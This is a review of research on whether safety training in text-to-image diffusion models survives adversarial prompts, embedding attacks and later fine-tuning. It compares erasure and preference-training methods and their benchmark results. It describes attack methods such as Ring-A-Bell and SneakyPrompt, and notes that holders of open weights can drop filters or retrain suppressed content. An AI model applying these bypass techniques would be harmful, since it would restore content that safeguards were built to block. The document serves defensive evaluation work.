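# How durable is trained-in safety in image generators under adversarial prompts and later fine-tuning?

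## What does it mean for trained-in safety to last?

A text-to-image diffusion model generates a picture from a written description. Stable Diffusion, a widely used example, has open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. These models learn from very large collections of web images, such as the LAION dataset, which contain pornography, violence and other material that developers do not want their products to generate. Developers and researchers therefore often train a finished model a second time so that it stops generating such material. Trained-in safety is the resulting suppression, which is stored in the model's parameters. It lasts to the extent that the model still produces safe images after someone has searched for inputs that defeat the suppression or has trained the model again for another purpose.

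### How the model makes an image

Training begins with damage. A program takes a real image, x₀, and mixes it with random noise, ε, in a proportion that depends on a time step t:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

At low t the picture is slightly grainy, and at the highest t almost nothing of it remains. The denoiser, the neural network at the centre of the model, receives the noisy image and estimates the noise that went in. Writing ε̂ for that estimate, the denoising loss is the average squared error over many images, noise samples and time steps:

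L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

Here c is the conditioning, the vectors that encode the prompt. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly, removing part of the predicted noise at each step. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved this procedure from pixels into a compressed representation, which a separate network decodes into a picture at the end. Stable Diffusion is based on that design.

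A diffusion model's training loss measures only how well the network removes noise from an image. It doesn't distinguish harmful images from harmless ones, so a model trained on both learns to generate both. Safety therefore has to come from something other than this loss. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment methods as an extra signal, added to this objective, that changes the denoiser so its samples better fit human intent or safety limits.

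The prompt conditions the image through a text encoder, a separate network that converts the prompt into vectors. The denoiser uses these vectors through cross-attention. At each layer, features of the half-finished image serve as queries and the text vectors supply keys and values, so each region of the image draws most on the vectors that match it best. Because the denoiser receives only these vectors and not the words, any vectors of the right shape will steer it, even if no sentence would produce them.

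### Learned words and small adapters

Many people who modify an image generator want something harmless, such as pictures of their own cat or illustrations in a house style. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal et al., 2022) introduced a way to do this without changing the model. The user supplies three to five images of an object, and an optimiser searches for one new vector in the text encoder's vocabulary that minimises the denoising loss on those images, while the denoiser and the encoder stay fixed. The user can then place this vector, called a learned embedding, in a sentence as if it were a noun. In the paper's comparisons, a single vector reproduced details, such as the colour pattern on a teapot, that human captions of up to 30 words failed to convey. A fixed model can therefore draw things that ordinary prompts do not produce, so blocking words in prompts may not prevent it from generating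 unwanted images.

The other common technique changes what the denoiser computes. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, comes from work on language models by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is a correction:

W′ = W + BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B, so a small r means fewer numbers to train and store. For the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adaptation from 350 GB to 35 MB. A user can merge the correction into the weights and later subtract it to get W back.

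Shenaj, Errica and Carta (2026), in *Not All Layers Are Created Equal*, call LoRA the de facto way to personalise image generators and note that Civitai and Hugging Face host thousands of personalised models. Full models often exceed 5 GB, according to *LoRAShield* (2025), so people share LoRA adapters and load several onto one base model. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) cites a study of 221,304 model assets on Civitai that flagged 33,804, about 15 percent, as targeting real individuals. The sites moderate largely by the descriptions, tags and sample images that uploaders provide.

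### Four safeguards, and where they sit

Developers can filter the training data so that the model learns from less of the unwanted material. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI ran a detector for sexual and other unsafe content over the LAION-5B collection. GLIDE's developers had earlier removed every image with a person in it. This safeguard is in the weights, because they encode less of the unwanted material. However, it requires training the model from scratch, which takes a lot of compute, and the detector's mistakes carry over into the training data. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on erasure, cites evidence that some unsafe concepts get past such detectors.

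Filters on prompts and images are separate programs around the model. The safety checker that ships with Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, replaces explicit images with black ones. Prompt filtering is difficult because offensive wording and unsafe images are only weakly related. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated 8,015 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had three experts label each one; 42 percent were unsafe. Prompts from the forum 4chan, all of which an automated scorer rated as clearly offensive, produced unsafe images 23 percent of the time. Prompts from a benchmark called I2P produced them 41 percent of the time, though the scorer put only 1.5 percent of those prompts in its offensive band. Once the weights are public, whoever runs the model can leave out either kind of filter.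 They can also leave out methods that steer the denoiser away from unsafe content during generation, which *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) classifies as a separate group, because these methods are part of the sampling code and don't change the weights.

Concept erasure changes the weights of an existing model so that it no longer renders a named concept. Two such methods, ESD and UCE, both define the concept in words. ESD trains the denoiser to move its noise prediction away from the one a frozen copy would make for a word such as "nudity". UCE rewrites the matrices that receive the text vectors, so that one concept maps onto another or onto an empty string.

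Preference training also changes the weights, but it works from examples of better and worse output. In *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) paired each unsafe image with a near-copy from which they had removed the unsafe element. They then tuned the model to favour the safe image using direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that needs no separate reward model. They call their method, DUO, a form of unlearning, so it overlaps with erasure. The distinction still matters for reading the evidence, because *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark paper, tests eleven safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and none of them trains on preference pairs. How an erased model responds to adversarial prompts or later fine-tuning suggests what to look for in a preference-trained model, but does not establish how that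 model will respond.

*AEGIS* describes fine-tuning the weights as able to "fundamentally remove" unwanted concepts. The design of DUO gives some reason to doubt this even before any test. Park and colleagues trained DUO as a LoRA of rank 32, so their safe model equals the original weights plus a small correction. Researchers use the tests below to try to find out whether such a correction deletes an ability or covers it up.

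### Three tests of durability

The tests differ in how much of the model a tester can reach.

With text-only access, the tester types prompts and looks at the images, as a user of a hosted service would. The harder version of this test uses adversarial prompts, which are found by search and make the model produce suppressed images. Park and colleagues include two methods for finding such prompts, Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt, and describe both as working without access to the diffusion model.

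A tester with access to the model's internal inputs can bypass its vocabulary. The weights stay fixed while an optimiser learns an embedding that brings back the suppressed content, much as textual inversion learns one for a particular cat. This requires gradients, which measure how each change of input affects the loss, so in practice the tester needs a copy of the model. Park and colleagues do this with a method called Concept Inversion.

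Anyone with access to the weights can train the model further. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data for an ordinary purpose, such as teaching the model a new drawing style, but it may remove safety as a side effect. Alam and colleagues call the person who does this an "unintentional attacker". Deliberate retraining aims to make the model produce the suppressed content again.

Anyone who can train a model's weights can also supply vectors and type prompts, so a model with open weights faces all three tests. A hosted service can limit the public to text, but a provider that fine-tunes its model for customers runs the weight test itself, which is the case Alam and colleagues consider. A model that stays safe after fine-tuning on holiday photographs may still produce unsafe images when given an unusual prompt, so passing the weight test does not guarantee passing the others. Each claim of durability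 therefore needs a named test and a baseline, to show how far the attack moves the rate of unsafe images from its earlier level and how close the rate comes to that of the model before any suppression.

### How researchers score the results

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield an image a detector calls unsafe. The defense success rate is the share that don't. Chen and colleagues use a relative measure, the erasure proportion, the fraction of the original model's unsafe images that disappear after treatment. A 90 percent erasure proportion leaves 5 unsafe images per 100 prompts if the original model gave 50, and 0.5 per 100 if it gave 5, so the figure means little without the baseline.

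There are two main kinds of detector. NudeNet finds exposed body parts but does not detect violence. Vision-language judges, such as LLaVA-Guard, classify images against a broader set of harms. Alam and colleagues combine the two. They dropped an older classifier, Q16, because other researchers had found it unreliable. Detectors also differ in strictness. Chen and colleagues compared four approaches with their experts' labels and traced many disagreements to different levels of tolerance and to abstract or artistic images.

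Safety scores need to be read alongside quality scores, because a model that produces only unrecognizable images never produces an unsafe one. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, as represented by a standard image-recognition network, and lower is better. CLIP score measures the similarity between the embeddings of an image and its prompt, and higher is better. In the SPQR results, a method called EraseDiff scores 0.988 for safety but 0.050 for quality, on a scale where the worst method in the comparison scores near zero, so it suppresses much besides harmful content.

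SPQR also has a robustness score, R = 1/(1 + exp(Δh)), where Δh is the rise in harmfulness after fine-tuning. As written, the formula gives 0.5 when harmfulness does not change, but the published values do not seem to follow it. The method SalUn starts with a safety score of 0.998, or 0.2 percent harmful images. Its harmfulness can fall by at most 0.2 percentage points, which caps R at about 0.55, yet the reported value after full fine-tuning on general images is 0.726. Perhaps the two figures rest on different prompts. Either way, R can be used to rank methods, which is how Alam and colleagues recommend reading their overall score, but not to work out how many harmful images came back.

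### What a judge's errors do to small numbers

Alam and colleagues checked their automated judge against the majority vote of three annotators, who labelled 250 images as safe or unsafe. Averaged over five categories of harm, the judge reached an F1 of 0.87 (F1 combines the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that are flagged). It flagged 10 percent of safe images and missed 11 percent of unsafe ones. Violence was the hardest category, where it flagged 14 percent of safe images and missed 17 percent of unsafe ones.

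These are respectable figures for a set in which unsafe images are common, and the F1 and the error rates together imply that about two in five of the 250 were unsafe. They look very different when unsafe images are rare. If p is the true share of unsafe images, a judge with these error rates flags 0.89p + 0.10(1 − p) of them all:

| True share unsafe | Share flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
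| 0% | 10.0% | none |
| 1% | 10.8% | 8% |
| 2% | 11.6% | 15% |
| 10% | 17.9% | 50% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 90% |

If the judge wrongly flagged 10 percent of safe images in the benchmark, even a perfectly safe model would get an unsafe rate of 10 percent. SPQR reports rates as low as 0.2 percent, so the judge's false-alarm rate must have been far lower in the benchmark than in the check. The most likely reason is that the 250 images in the check included many borderline safe ones, while most output of a heavily suppressed model is plainly harmless.

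That makes the low numbers credible but not precise. If the judge raises no false alarms but misses 11 percent of unsafe images, a reported rate of 1 percent means a true rate of 1.1 percent, and a reported 2 percent means 2.2. If it also wrongly flags one safe image in a hundred, a reported 1 percent could mean no unsafe images at all, and a reported 2 percent would mean about 1.1. The judge could also miss more than it did in the check, because unsafe content that gets past suppression may be partial or oddly drawn. If it misses half of that content, a true rate of 2 percent is reported as 1. A reported 1 percent for one method and 2 percent for another is therefore weak evidence that the first is safer, unless people have looked at the flagged images, which at these rates number only ten or twenty per thousand.

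Large changes can be measured much more reliably than small ones. With the error rates from the human check, a true rise from 10 to 50 percent would be measured as a rise from 18 to 50 percent, which understates the increase by about a fifth. This assumes that the judge's error rates are the same before and after the change. Fine-tuning can alter those rates by changing how the images look. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors may misclassify artistic nudity and medical imagery, and they fine-tune on art and medical scans, among other data.

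## What does preference training change in an image generator?

Preference training starts from a finished model and a set of comparisons, each with a prompt and two images, one marked as better. In safety training the better image is the safe one, and the developer adjusts the model so that a prompt for something harmful produces an image like it. Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for image generators, uses the denoising error instead of a reward model to measure which image the model is more likely to generate.

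### The DPO loss, term by term

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, write the loss for one comparison as:

L_DPO = −log σ( −β · [ (L(x⁺) − L_ref(x⁺)) − (L(x⁻) − L_ref(x⁻)) ] )

Here x⁺ is the safe image and x⁻ is the unsafe one. L(x) is the denoising error on x for the model being trained, given the prompt. L_ref(x) is the same error for the reference model, a copy frozen before safety training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developer sets.

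The difference L(x⁺) − L_ref(x⁺) is how much the error on the safe image has risen since safety training began, so it is negative if the model now denoises that image better. L(x⁻) − L_ref(x⁻) is the same measure for the unsafe image. If d is the whole square bracket, the loss simplifies to log(1 + e^(βd)). It starts at log 2, because d is zero before safety training, and shrinks as d becomes negative, which happens when the model gets better at denoising the safe image, worse at denoising the unsafe one, or both. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error, a model can lower it without becoming any worse at denoising the unsafe image.

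The formula comes from a trade-off that Park and colleagues derive step by step. Suppose a reward r(x) scores every image. The developer looks for a model whose images earn a high average reward, minus a penalty of β times the model's divergence from the original. This problem has an exact solution:

p*(x) = p_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where p_ref(x) is the original model's probability of generating x, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. DPO solves this equation for the reward and inserts the result into a standard model of comparisons, in which x⁺ beats x⁻ with probability σ(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻)). The unknown Z cancels, and the reward disappears as a separate object. One obstacle remains for diffusion models. Nobody can compute their probability for a given image exactly, because it sums over every path from noise to that image. Diffusion-DPO replaces it with a bound made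 of denoising errors, in which a lower error stands for a higher probability.

The solution p* multiplies the original probability of each image by a factor that is above zero for any finite reward. An unsafe image that the original model could generate therefore becomes rarer in the ideal result, but not impossible. In safety data the safe image wins every comparison, so no finite reward gap between safe and unsafe images fits the data perfectly. In practice, the shape of the loss stops the gap from growing.

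### Why the training pressure fades

The gradient of the loss with respect to d is β · σ(βd). The factor σ(βd), called the gradient weight, is the probability that the current model assigns to the wrong ranking of the two images. It starts at 0.5.

Suppose β = 500, a value Park and colleagues recommend for defending against adversarial prompts. If training has lowered the error on the safe image by 0.001 and raised it on the unsafe image by 0.001, each relative to the reference model, the gap is 0.002, βd is −1, and the weight has dropped to 0.27. At a gap of 0.01, βd is −5 and the weight is 0.007, about a seventy-fifth of its initial value. These gaps are illustrative, not measured.

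| Gap between the pair | Weight at β = 100 | Weight at β = 500 | Weight at β = 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.002 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.007 | below 0.0001 |

β also multiplies the whole gradient, so Park and colleagues divide the learning rate by the same factor whenever they raise β. The initial push is then equal across settings, and β mainly determines how far apart the two images must be before the push fades. A small β makes the push last longer, which in their experiments suppressed more unsafe content but also did more damage to other images. As β approaches zero, the push stops fading and training simply lowers the error on safe images and raises it on unsafe ones, which degraded the output.

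Because the gradient fades, training largely stops once the model separates the pairs in its dataset, so much depends on which pairs the developer chose. The resulting suppression is not necessarily weak, because the sampler applies the denoiser dozens of times to produce one image, and a small shift at each step can add up to a different picture.

### DUO: pairs that differ only in the unsafe part

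Training a model to avoid a nude picture of a woman in a forest could also teach it to avoid women and forests. Pairing that picture with a safe one that shares the woman and the forest singles out nudity as the thing to avoid. Park and colleagues found that swapping a word in the prompt did not produce such a match, because the scene changed along with the clothing. Instead, they use an editing technique called SDEdit to preserve the composition. They add noise to the unsafe image until mostly its coarse layout remains, then have the model denoise it with guidance away from the unsafe concept. For nudity, a detector then checks both images, and the software regenerates the safe image if it contains nudity and the unsafe one if it doesn't.

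The nudity dataset has only 256 pairs, and varying the number of pairs showed little gain beyond 64. Training on violence was less stable, so Park and colleagues split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, trained a LoRA for each and merged the four.

DUO's LoRA leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged because the prompt enters the denoiser there, and changing them could tie the suppression to particular wordings. Park and colleagues wanted the model to lose the visual features themselves, so they applied the LoRA to the other layers, which process the partly denoised image.

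They also found that the penalty built into DPO did not protect the rest of the model well enough, and added an output-preserving term:

L_prior = ‖ε̂_ref(x_T) − ε̂(x_T)‖²

This term compares the noise estimates of the old and new models at x_T, the last time step. The input there is pure noise, so keeping the new model's output close to the old one's should not preserve the new model's knowledge of unsafe images. Without the term, pictures of ordinary scenes became unrecognisable at low β.

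Training Stable Diffusion 1.4 to suppress nudity barely changed its FID, which went from 13.52 for the original model to 13.65 at β = 500 and 13.59 at β = 250. For violence, FID was 13.37 at β = 1000 but 18.28 at β = 500, where suppression was stronger. Park and colleagues note this steeper trade-off without explaining it, but they suggest that violence is harder to suppress than nudity because it is a more abstract and complex concept. They also acknowledge that the model may get worse at generating harmless things that look very similar to the removed content, and suggest adding such lookalikes to the training pairs.

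### AlignGuard: one adapter for each kind of harm

DUO handles a concept or two at a time. To suppress hundreds, Liu and colleagues built CoProV2, a dataset covering 723 harmful concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. A language model writes captions about each concept, then rewrites each caption to remove the harm. The image generator that will undergo safety training makes an image from each version. This yields 23,690 pairs, 15,690 of them for training. The images in a pair match less closely than DUO's because each comes from its own prompt, but the process needs no human labels and covers far more concepts.

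Each pair enters the loss twice:

L = L_DPO(x⁺, x⁻, harmful prompt) + L_DPO(x⁺, x⁻, safe prompt)

The term with the harmful prompt trains the model to draw the safe image even though the prompt asks for something else. On its own, this also trains the model to ignore prompts. The term with the safe prompt counters this because the safe image matches that prompt. When Liu and colleagues removed the safe-prompt term, the share of inappropriate images on their test prompts rose from 7 to 16 percent, and CLIP score fell from 32.3 to 30.8.

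They also tried training the model to prefer a plain black image, the nearest equivalent of a chatbot's refusal. This left 21 percent of images inappropriate and worsened FID from 71 to 85. A safe image that resembles the unsafe one is evidently an easier training target than a black one.

A single adapter for everything worked poorly. A knife in a kitchen is harmless and a knife in a scene of harassment is not, and Liu and colleagues reasoned that a network would find the relevant visual patterns more easily within one category. They therefore trained seven "safety experts", one LoRA of rank 4 per category, and merged them with a procedure they call Co-Merge. It works in three steps:

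1. The software runs 100 harmful prompts, drawn evenly from the categories, through the model with each expert loaded in turn.
2. For every neuron position in the LoRA, it records which expert responds most strongly to each prompt.
3. The merged LoRA takes each neuron from the expert that came out strongest most often.

The merged adapter left 7 percent of images inappropriate. The paper reports 16 percent for a single LoRA trained on all categories together, but the seven category scores listed with that figure average closer to 20 percent.

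Co-Merge assumes that different harms occupy different neurons. The experts' individual scores only partly support this. Every expert reduced every category of harm, and the hate expert did better on sexual prompts (11 percent inappropriate) than the sexual expert (16 percent). Liu and colleagues attribute the overlap to shared visual features, such as blood in both violent and self-harm scenes. Alternatively, much of what each expert learns may be a general shift towards tamer pictures, with a smaller part specific to its category.

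The finished Stable Diffusion 1.5 model reduced the rate of inappropriate images from 51 to 7 percent on the CoProV2 test prompts and from 36 to 11 percent on I2P, which was not used in training. On 8,000 prompts about 200 concepts outside the dataset, the rate fell from 41 to 6 percent. Inappropriate images were detected with NudeNet and Q16. Alam and colleagues left Q16, the older classifier, out of their benchmark because they considered it unreliable. Liu and colleagues advise merging the final LoRA into the weights before a public release, which they expect to make the safety training harder to reverse.

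### SafeDiffusion-R1: rewards for the model's own images

DUO and AlignGuard train on images made beforehand, which may stop resembling the model's output as the model changes. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, May 2026) instead used online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps generating new images during training and a score for each image determines the next update.

The score comes from HPSv2, a network in the style of CLIP that places images and texts in one vector space, where a picture and a fitting description point in similar directions. Ordinarily the reward would be the similarity between the image vector and the prompt vector. For a harmful prompt, that would reward harmful images. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by steering the prompt vector. They average the vectors of some safe descriptions, subtract the average for some unsafe ones, and scale the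 result to length one, which gives a safety direction v. If a prompt's vector z points away from v, they replace it:

z′ = (z + αv) / ‖z + αv‖, with α = 0.5

The reward is the similarity between the image and z′, so the highest-scoring image matches a safer version of the request. The method needs no image pairs and no classifier trained to tell safe images from unsafe ones.

The updates follow group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. For each prompt the model generates a group of images, and each image receives an advantage:

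A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes the denoising steps behind above-average images more likely and those behind below-average images less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the best image in a group a sizeable positive weight even when all the images score almost the same, so the training signal does not fade as the DPO gradient does. A cap on each update and a penalty for moving too far from the previous version limit how much the model changes.

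The training data consist of text alone, more than 1,900 prompts about nudity and 7,100 harmless ones about things like object counts and positions. Kumar and colleagues report that inappropriate images on I2P fell from 48.9 to 18.07 percent and that nudity detections fell from 646 to 15. The two results belong to different versions of the model:

| Model | Inappropriate images on I2P | Nudity detections on I2P |
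|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.9% | 646 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, main version | 18.07% | 31 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, "Unsafe Anchor" version | 33.43% | 15 |

The "Unsafe Anchor" version penalises unsafe output but has no positive anchors to steer towards. It produces the fewest nudity detections but lets through nearly twice as many inappropriate images of other kinds as the main version. The detector exaggerates its lead on nudity by counting feet, bellies and armpits. If only breasts, genitals and buttocks count, the original model has 304 detections, the main version 4 and the "Unsafe Anchor" version 3.

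Although the harmful prompts in training concerned nudity, the main version also improved in other categories. Violent images, for instance, fell from 46 to 17 percent. AlignGuard's experts showed a similar spillover. The effect on quality was mixed. Accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects in the right arrangement, rose from 42 to 48 percent, partly because some training prompts resembled the test's. With nudity prompts alone, it reached 44 percent. FID worsened from 37 to 52, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to the synthetic images used in training. They interpret the change as a shift in style more than a sign of poor pictures.

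### T2I-SPO: letting quality into the comparison

When safety alone decides every comparison, a dull or inaccurate safe image beats a good unsafe one every time. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation*, argue that this teaches a model to sacrifice quality. Their method, T2I-SPO, gives every image a combined score:

R_λ = R − λC

Each image in a pair is scored as R − λC, where R is a quality score from an existing model of human preferences, C is a safety cost, and λ is 0.15. The higher-scoring image is labeled as preferred, and the generator is trained on these pairs with the DPO loss. An unsafe image can therefore be preferred even if its safety cost is 10 points above its partner's, as long as its quality score is more than 1.5 points higher. As λ grows, safety decides every comparison and the method becomes the kind of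 training that DUO and AlignGuard use.

Ruan and colleagues compute the safety cost with a network they trained on about 90,000 image pairs, for which GPT-4o judged which image was more harmful. The preference training uses 10,760 pairs. In 8,265 of them, the safe image is a repainted copy of the harmful one, much as in DUO, and the remaining 2,495 contain two safe images of different quality. When the loss on a pair stops falling, the method also trains on altered copies of that pair, so that hard examples keep affecting the model.

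On I2P's sexual prompts, T2I-SPO reduced the share of inappropriate images from 31.9 to 4.4 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for AlignGuard. Across all seven I2P categories, AlignGuard did better, with 13.2 percent to T2I-SPO's 17.1 percent, but its quality score fell while T2I-SPO kept the original model's score. The comparison is also an independent check on AlignGuard, whose developers had measured 11 percent on the same benchmark.

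### Models that draw in a few steps

Developers increasingly distil image generators, which means training a faster copy that needs two to eight denoising steps instead of 50 to 100. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, an October 2026 paper, argue that the usual DPO loss suits these copies badly. In an ordinary diffusion model the error in the noise and the error in the finished image are the same up to a known factor:

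‖x₀ − f(xₜ)‖² = ((1 − αₜ)/αₜ) · ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ)‖²

where f(xₜ) is the clean image implied by the model's noise estimate. Some distilled models compute f(xₜ) differently, mixing part of the noisy input back in, and the equation no longer holds. The noise error is then a poor stand-in for the probability of an image.

Patel and colleagues' method, CePU, keeps the form of DPO but replaces the noise error with a consistency error. The software adds two neighbouring levels of noise to the same image, and the model predicts the clean image from each. The consistency error is the squared difference between the two predictions. Distilled models of this kind learn to make those predictions agree, so the new loss acts on the behaviour that produces their images. Patel and colleagues call the replacement a heuristic. It drops some terms from the exact formula, and they do not claim that it always ranks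 images the same way. A separate retention term keeps the model's predictions on safe prompts close to its old ones.

The argument against the older loss is overstated, at least for nudity. On I2P prompts, the distilled model SD-Turbo produced 308 nudity detections before training, 26 after DUO, 21 after plain DPO, 9 after AlignGuard and 3 after CePU. The older methods therefore removed between 92 and 97 percent of these detections. They were less effective at removing a celebrity's likeness. On the distilled model DreamShaper-V7-LCM, a classifier recognised one actor in 80 percent of images before training, 34 percent after AlignGuard, 28 percent after DUO and 19 percent after CePU.

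Patel and colleagues also note that preference training in general is limited by its need for a preferred alternative. A nude figure has an obvious safe counterpart in a clothed one, but a golf ball has no obvious substitute. For ordinary objects, they drop the preferred image from the loss and train only against the unwanted one.

### Which weights move

| Method | Training material | What training changes | Models tested |
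|---|---|---|---|
| DUO (Park and colleagues) | 256 edited image pairs for each of nudity and violence | Rank-32 LoRA outside the cross-attention layers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3 |
| AlignGuard (Liu and colleagues) | 15,690 pairs of prompts with generated images | Seven rank-4 LoRAs, merged into one | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 (Kumar and colleagues) | About 9,000 prompts | The denoiser | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
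| T2I-SPO (Ruan and colleagues) | 10,760 image pairs with quality and safety scores | The denoiser | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL |
| CePU (Patel and colleagues) | Edited pairs made with each distilled model | The distilled denoiser | Two DreamShaper models, SD-Turbo |

All five methods act on the denoiser, and all five include something that holds the new model close to an earlier version of itself, such as the frozen reference in DPO or the update limits in GRPO. Developers need this restraint to preserve the model's ability to generate images, but it also limits how much the training can remove. AlignGuard's experiments with LoRA size show the trade-off. Going from rank 4 to rank 8 cut inappropriate images from 7 to 3 percent but worsened FID from 71.0 to 73.4. Rank 16 worsened FID to 77.7 without improving safety further.

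## Does trained-in safety survive adversarial prompts?

A text-only attack requires only the access that any customer of a hosted service has. Plain requests for suppressed content often fail on a tuned model, so researchers have written programs that search for other wording.

Developers cannot list every synonym and indirect description of nudity in advance, which weakens erasure methods that start from words. DUO applies preference training to pictures instead, so its suppression should hold up whatever wording a prompt uses.

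### DUO and two lists of old prompts

Park and colleagues tested this idea with prompts that the developers of two attack programs had already made. Ring-A-Bell looks for text whose encoding is close to that of an unsafe prompt. SneakyPrompt rewords a prompt that a safety filter would block until the filter lets it through. The test used 95 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts from Ring-A-Bell, and 200 nudity prompts from SneakyPrompt, which its developers had fitted to the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

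For nudity, DUO reached a defense success rate of nearly 90 percent on both prompt lists. It changed ordinary images about as little as SPM, the best erasure method on that measure. NudeNet counted an image as nude if it detected exposed female breasts, genitalia or an anus, so an image that showed only bare buttocks counted as safe. The samples are small. If each of the 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts produced one image, a 90 percent rate means nine or ten unsafe images, and the true rate could plausibly be between 82 and 95 percent.

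The defense success rate also needs to be compared with how often the attacks work on a model without safety training. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ran the same two attacks on the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4. It produced nudity for 98 percent of the Ring-A-Bell prompts but only 43 percent of the SneakyPrompt ones. A 90 percent defense success rate therefore means that safety training removes about nine in ten of the unsafe images under Ring-A-Bell, but about three in four under SneakyPrompt, because more than half of the SneakyPrompt prompts fail even without safety training. These fractions are rough because the two teams may have used different prompts.

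Park and colleagues trained DUO with β, the constant that determines how soon the training pressure fades, set to 100, 250, 500, 1000 and 2000. They plotted defense success against preservation of the original model's behaviour for each value. To measure preservation, they gave the original and tuned models the same prompt and starting noise and compared the two images with LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's features. The preservation score is 1 − LPIPS, so identical images score 1. Lowering β at first makes the model much safer while changing ordinary pictures only slightly. After a sharp bend in the curve, lowering it further barely improves the defense, and the model quickly loses its earlier abilities. They recommend β = 500 against attacks that do not use the model's gradients and 250 against attacks that do.

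In the nudity results, DUO's reported CLIP score of 19.88 at β = 500 is probably a misprint, perhaps for 29.88, though the paper contains no correction. The original model scores 30.95, and a drop that large would mean that the model had largely stopped following prompts. When Liu and colleagues used the erasure method ESD-u to remove 723 concepts at once, for instance, the model's CLIP score fell to 19.01 and its FID rose from 70 to 117. DUO's FID at β = 500 barely differs from the original model's, and its CLIP score is 30.84 at β = 250, a setting that changes the model more. Park and colleagues also describe their scores as comparable to those of other methods.

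DUO defended less well against violence, and Park and colleagues give those results only as a chart. The judge, GPT-4o, may have contributed to the gap, along with the abstractness of violence. They asked it whether an image might be offensive, insulting, threatening or otherwise cause anxiety, so it could flag a gloomy picture in which nobody is hurt. The violence images they show for Ring-A-Bell come from the model trained at β = 500, the setting that clearly worsened FID, so the protection also reduced image quality more.

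They repeated the nudity test on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different denoiser architecture, and again report a successful defense in a chart. FID improved slightly, from 21.83 to 21.26 at β = 500. The evaluation was the same as for Stable Diffusion 1.4, apparently with the same prompts, so the newer model was tested on prompts that others had made to attack an older one.

### AlignGuard under four attacks

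Liu and colleagues used four attack programs to turn the test prompts in their own dataset, CoProV2, into prompts that look innocent but still lead to unsafe images. Two were Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt, and the other two, MMA-Diffusion and P4D, also search for text. The table compares the results with the rates for the plain CoProV2 prompts.

| Prompts | Untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ESD-u (concept erasure) | AlignGuard |
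|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CoProV2 | 51% | 22% | 7% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| P4D | 48% | 23% | 7% |
| SneakyPrompt | 57% | 21% | 9% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 67% | 43% | 12% |

AlignGuard has the lowest rate of unsafe images in every row, but most rows are a weak test. P4D and MMA-Diffusion prompts produced about as many unsafe images as plain prompts, or fewer, on all three models. SneakyPrompt made a small difference on the untuned model and almost none on the others. These results show that AlignGuard handles disguised wording about as well as plain wording, but the three attacks did not test it harder than plain prompts did.

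Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts raised the untuned model's unsafe rate to 67 percent and nearly doubled ESD-u's. AlignGuard still removed 82 percent of the unsafe images, close to the 86 percent it removed on plain prompts, while ESD-u fell from 57 percent to 36 percent. This fits the view that training on images holds up better under rewording than erasure based on words. But the comparison is uneven, because Liu and colleagues gave ESD-u only the names of the seven categories, while AlignGuard learned from thousands of detailed examples. They limited ESD-u this way because training it on all 723 concepts ruined its images. Their unsafe rate also depends partly on Q16, a classifier of doubtful reliability.

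### T2I-SPO and SafeDiffusion-R1

Ruan and colleagues found that T2I-SPO, which takes image quality into account as well as safety, produced fewer unsafe images than ESD-u and UCE on adversarial prompts. On SneakyPrompt prompts, 5.5 percent of its images were unsafe, compared with 9.0 percent for ESD-u and 12.0 percent for UCE. Its lead was small on MMA-Diffusion prompts, where the rates were 30.2, 33.8 and 36.8 percent, respectively.

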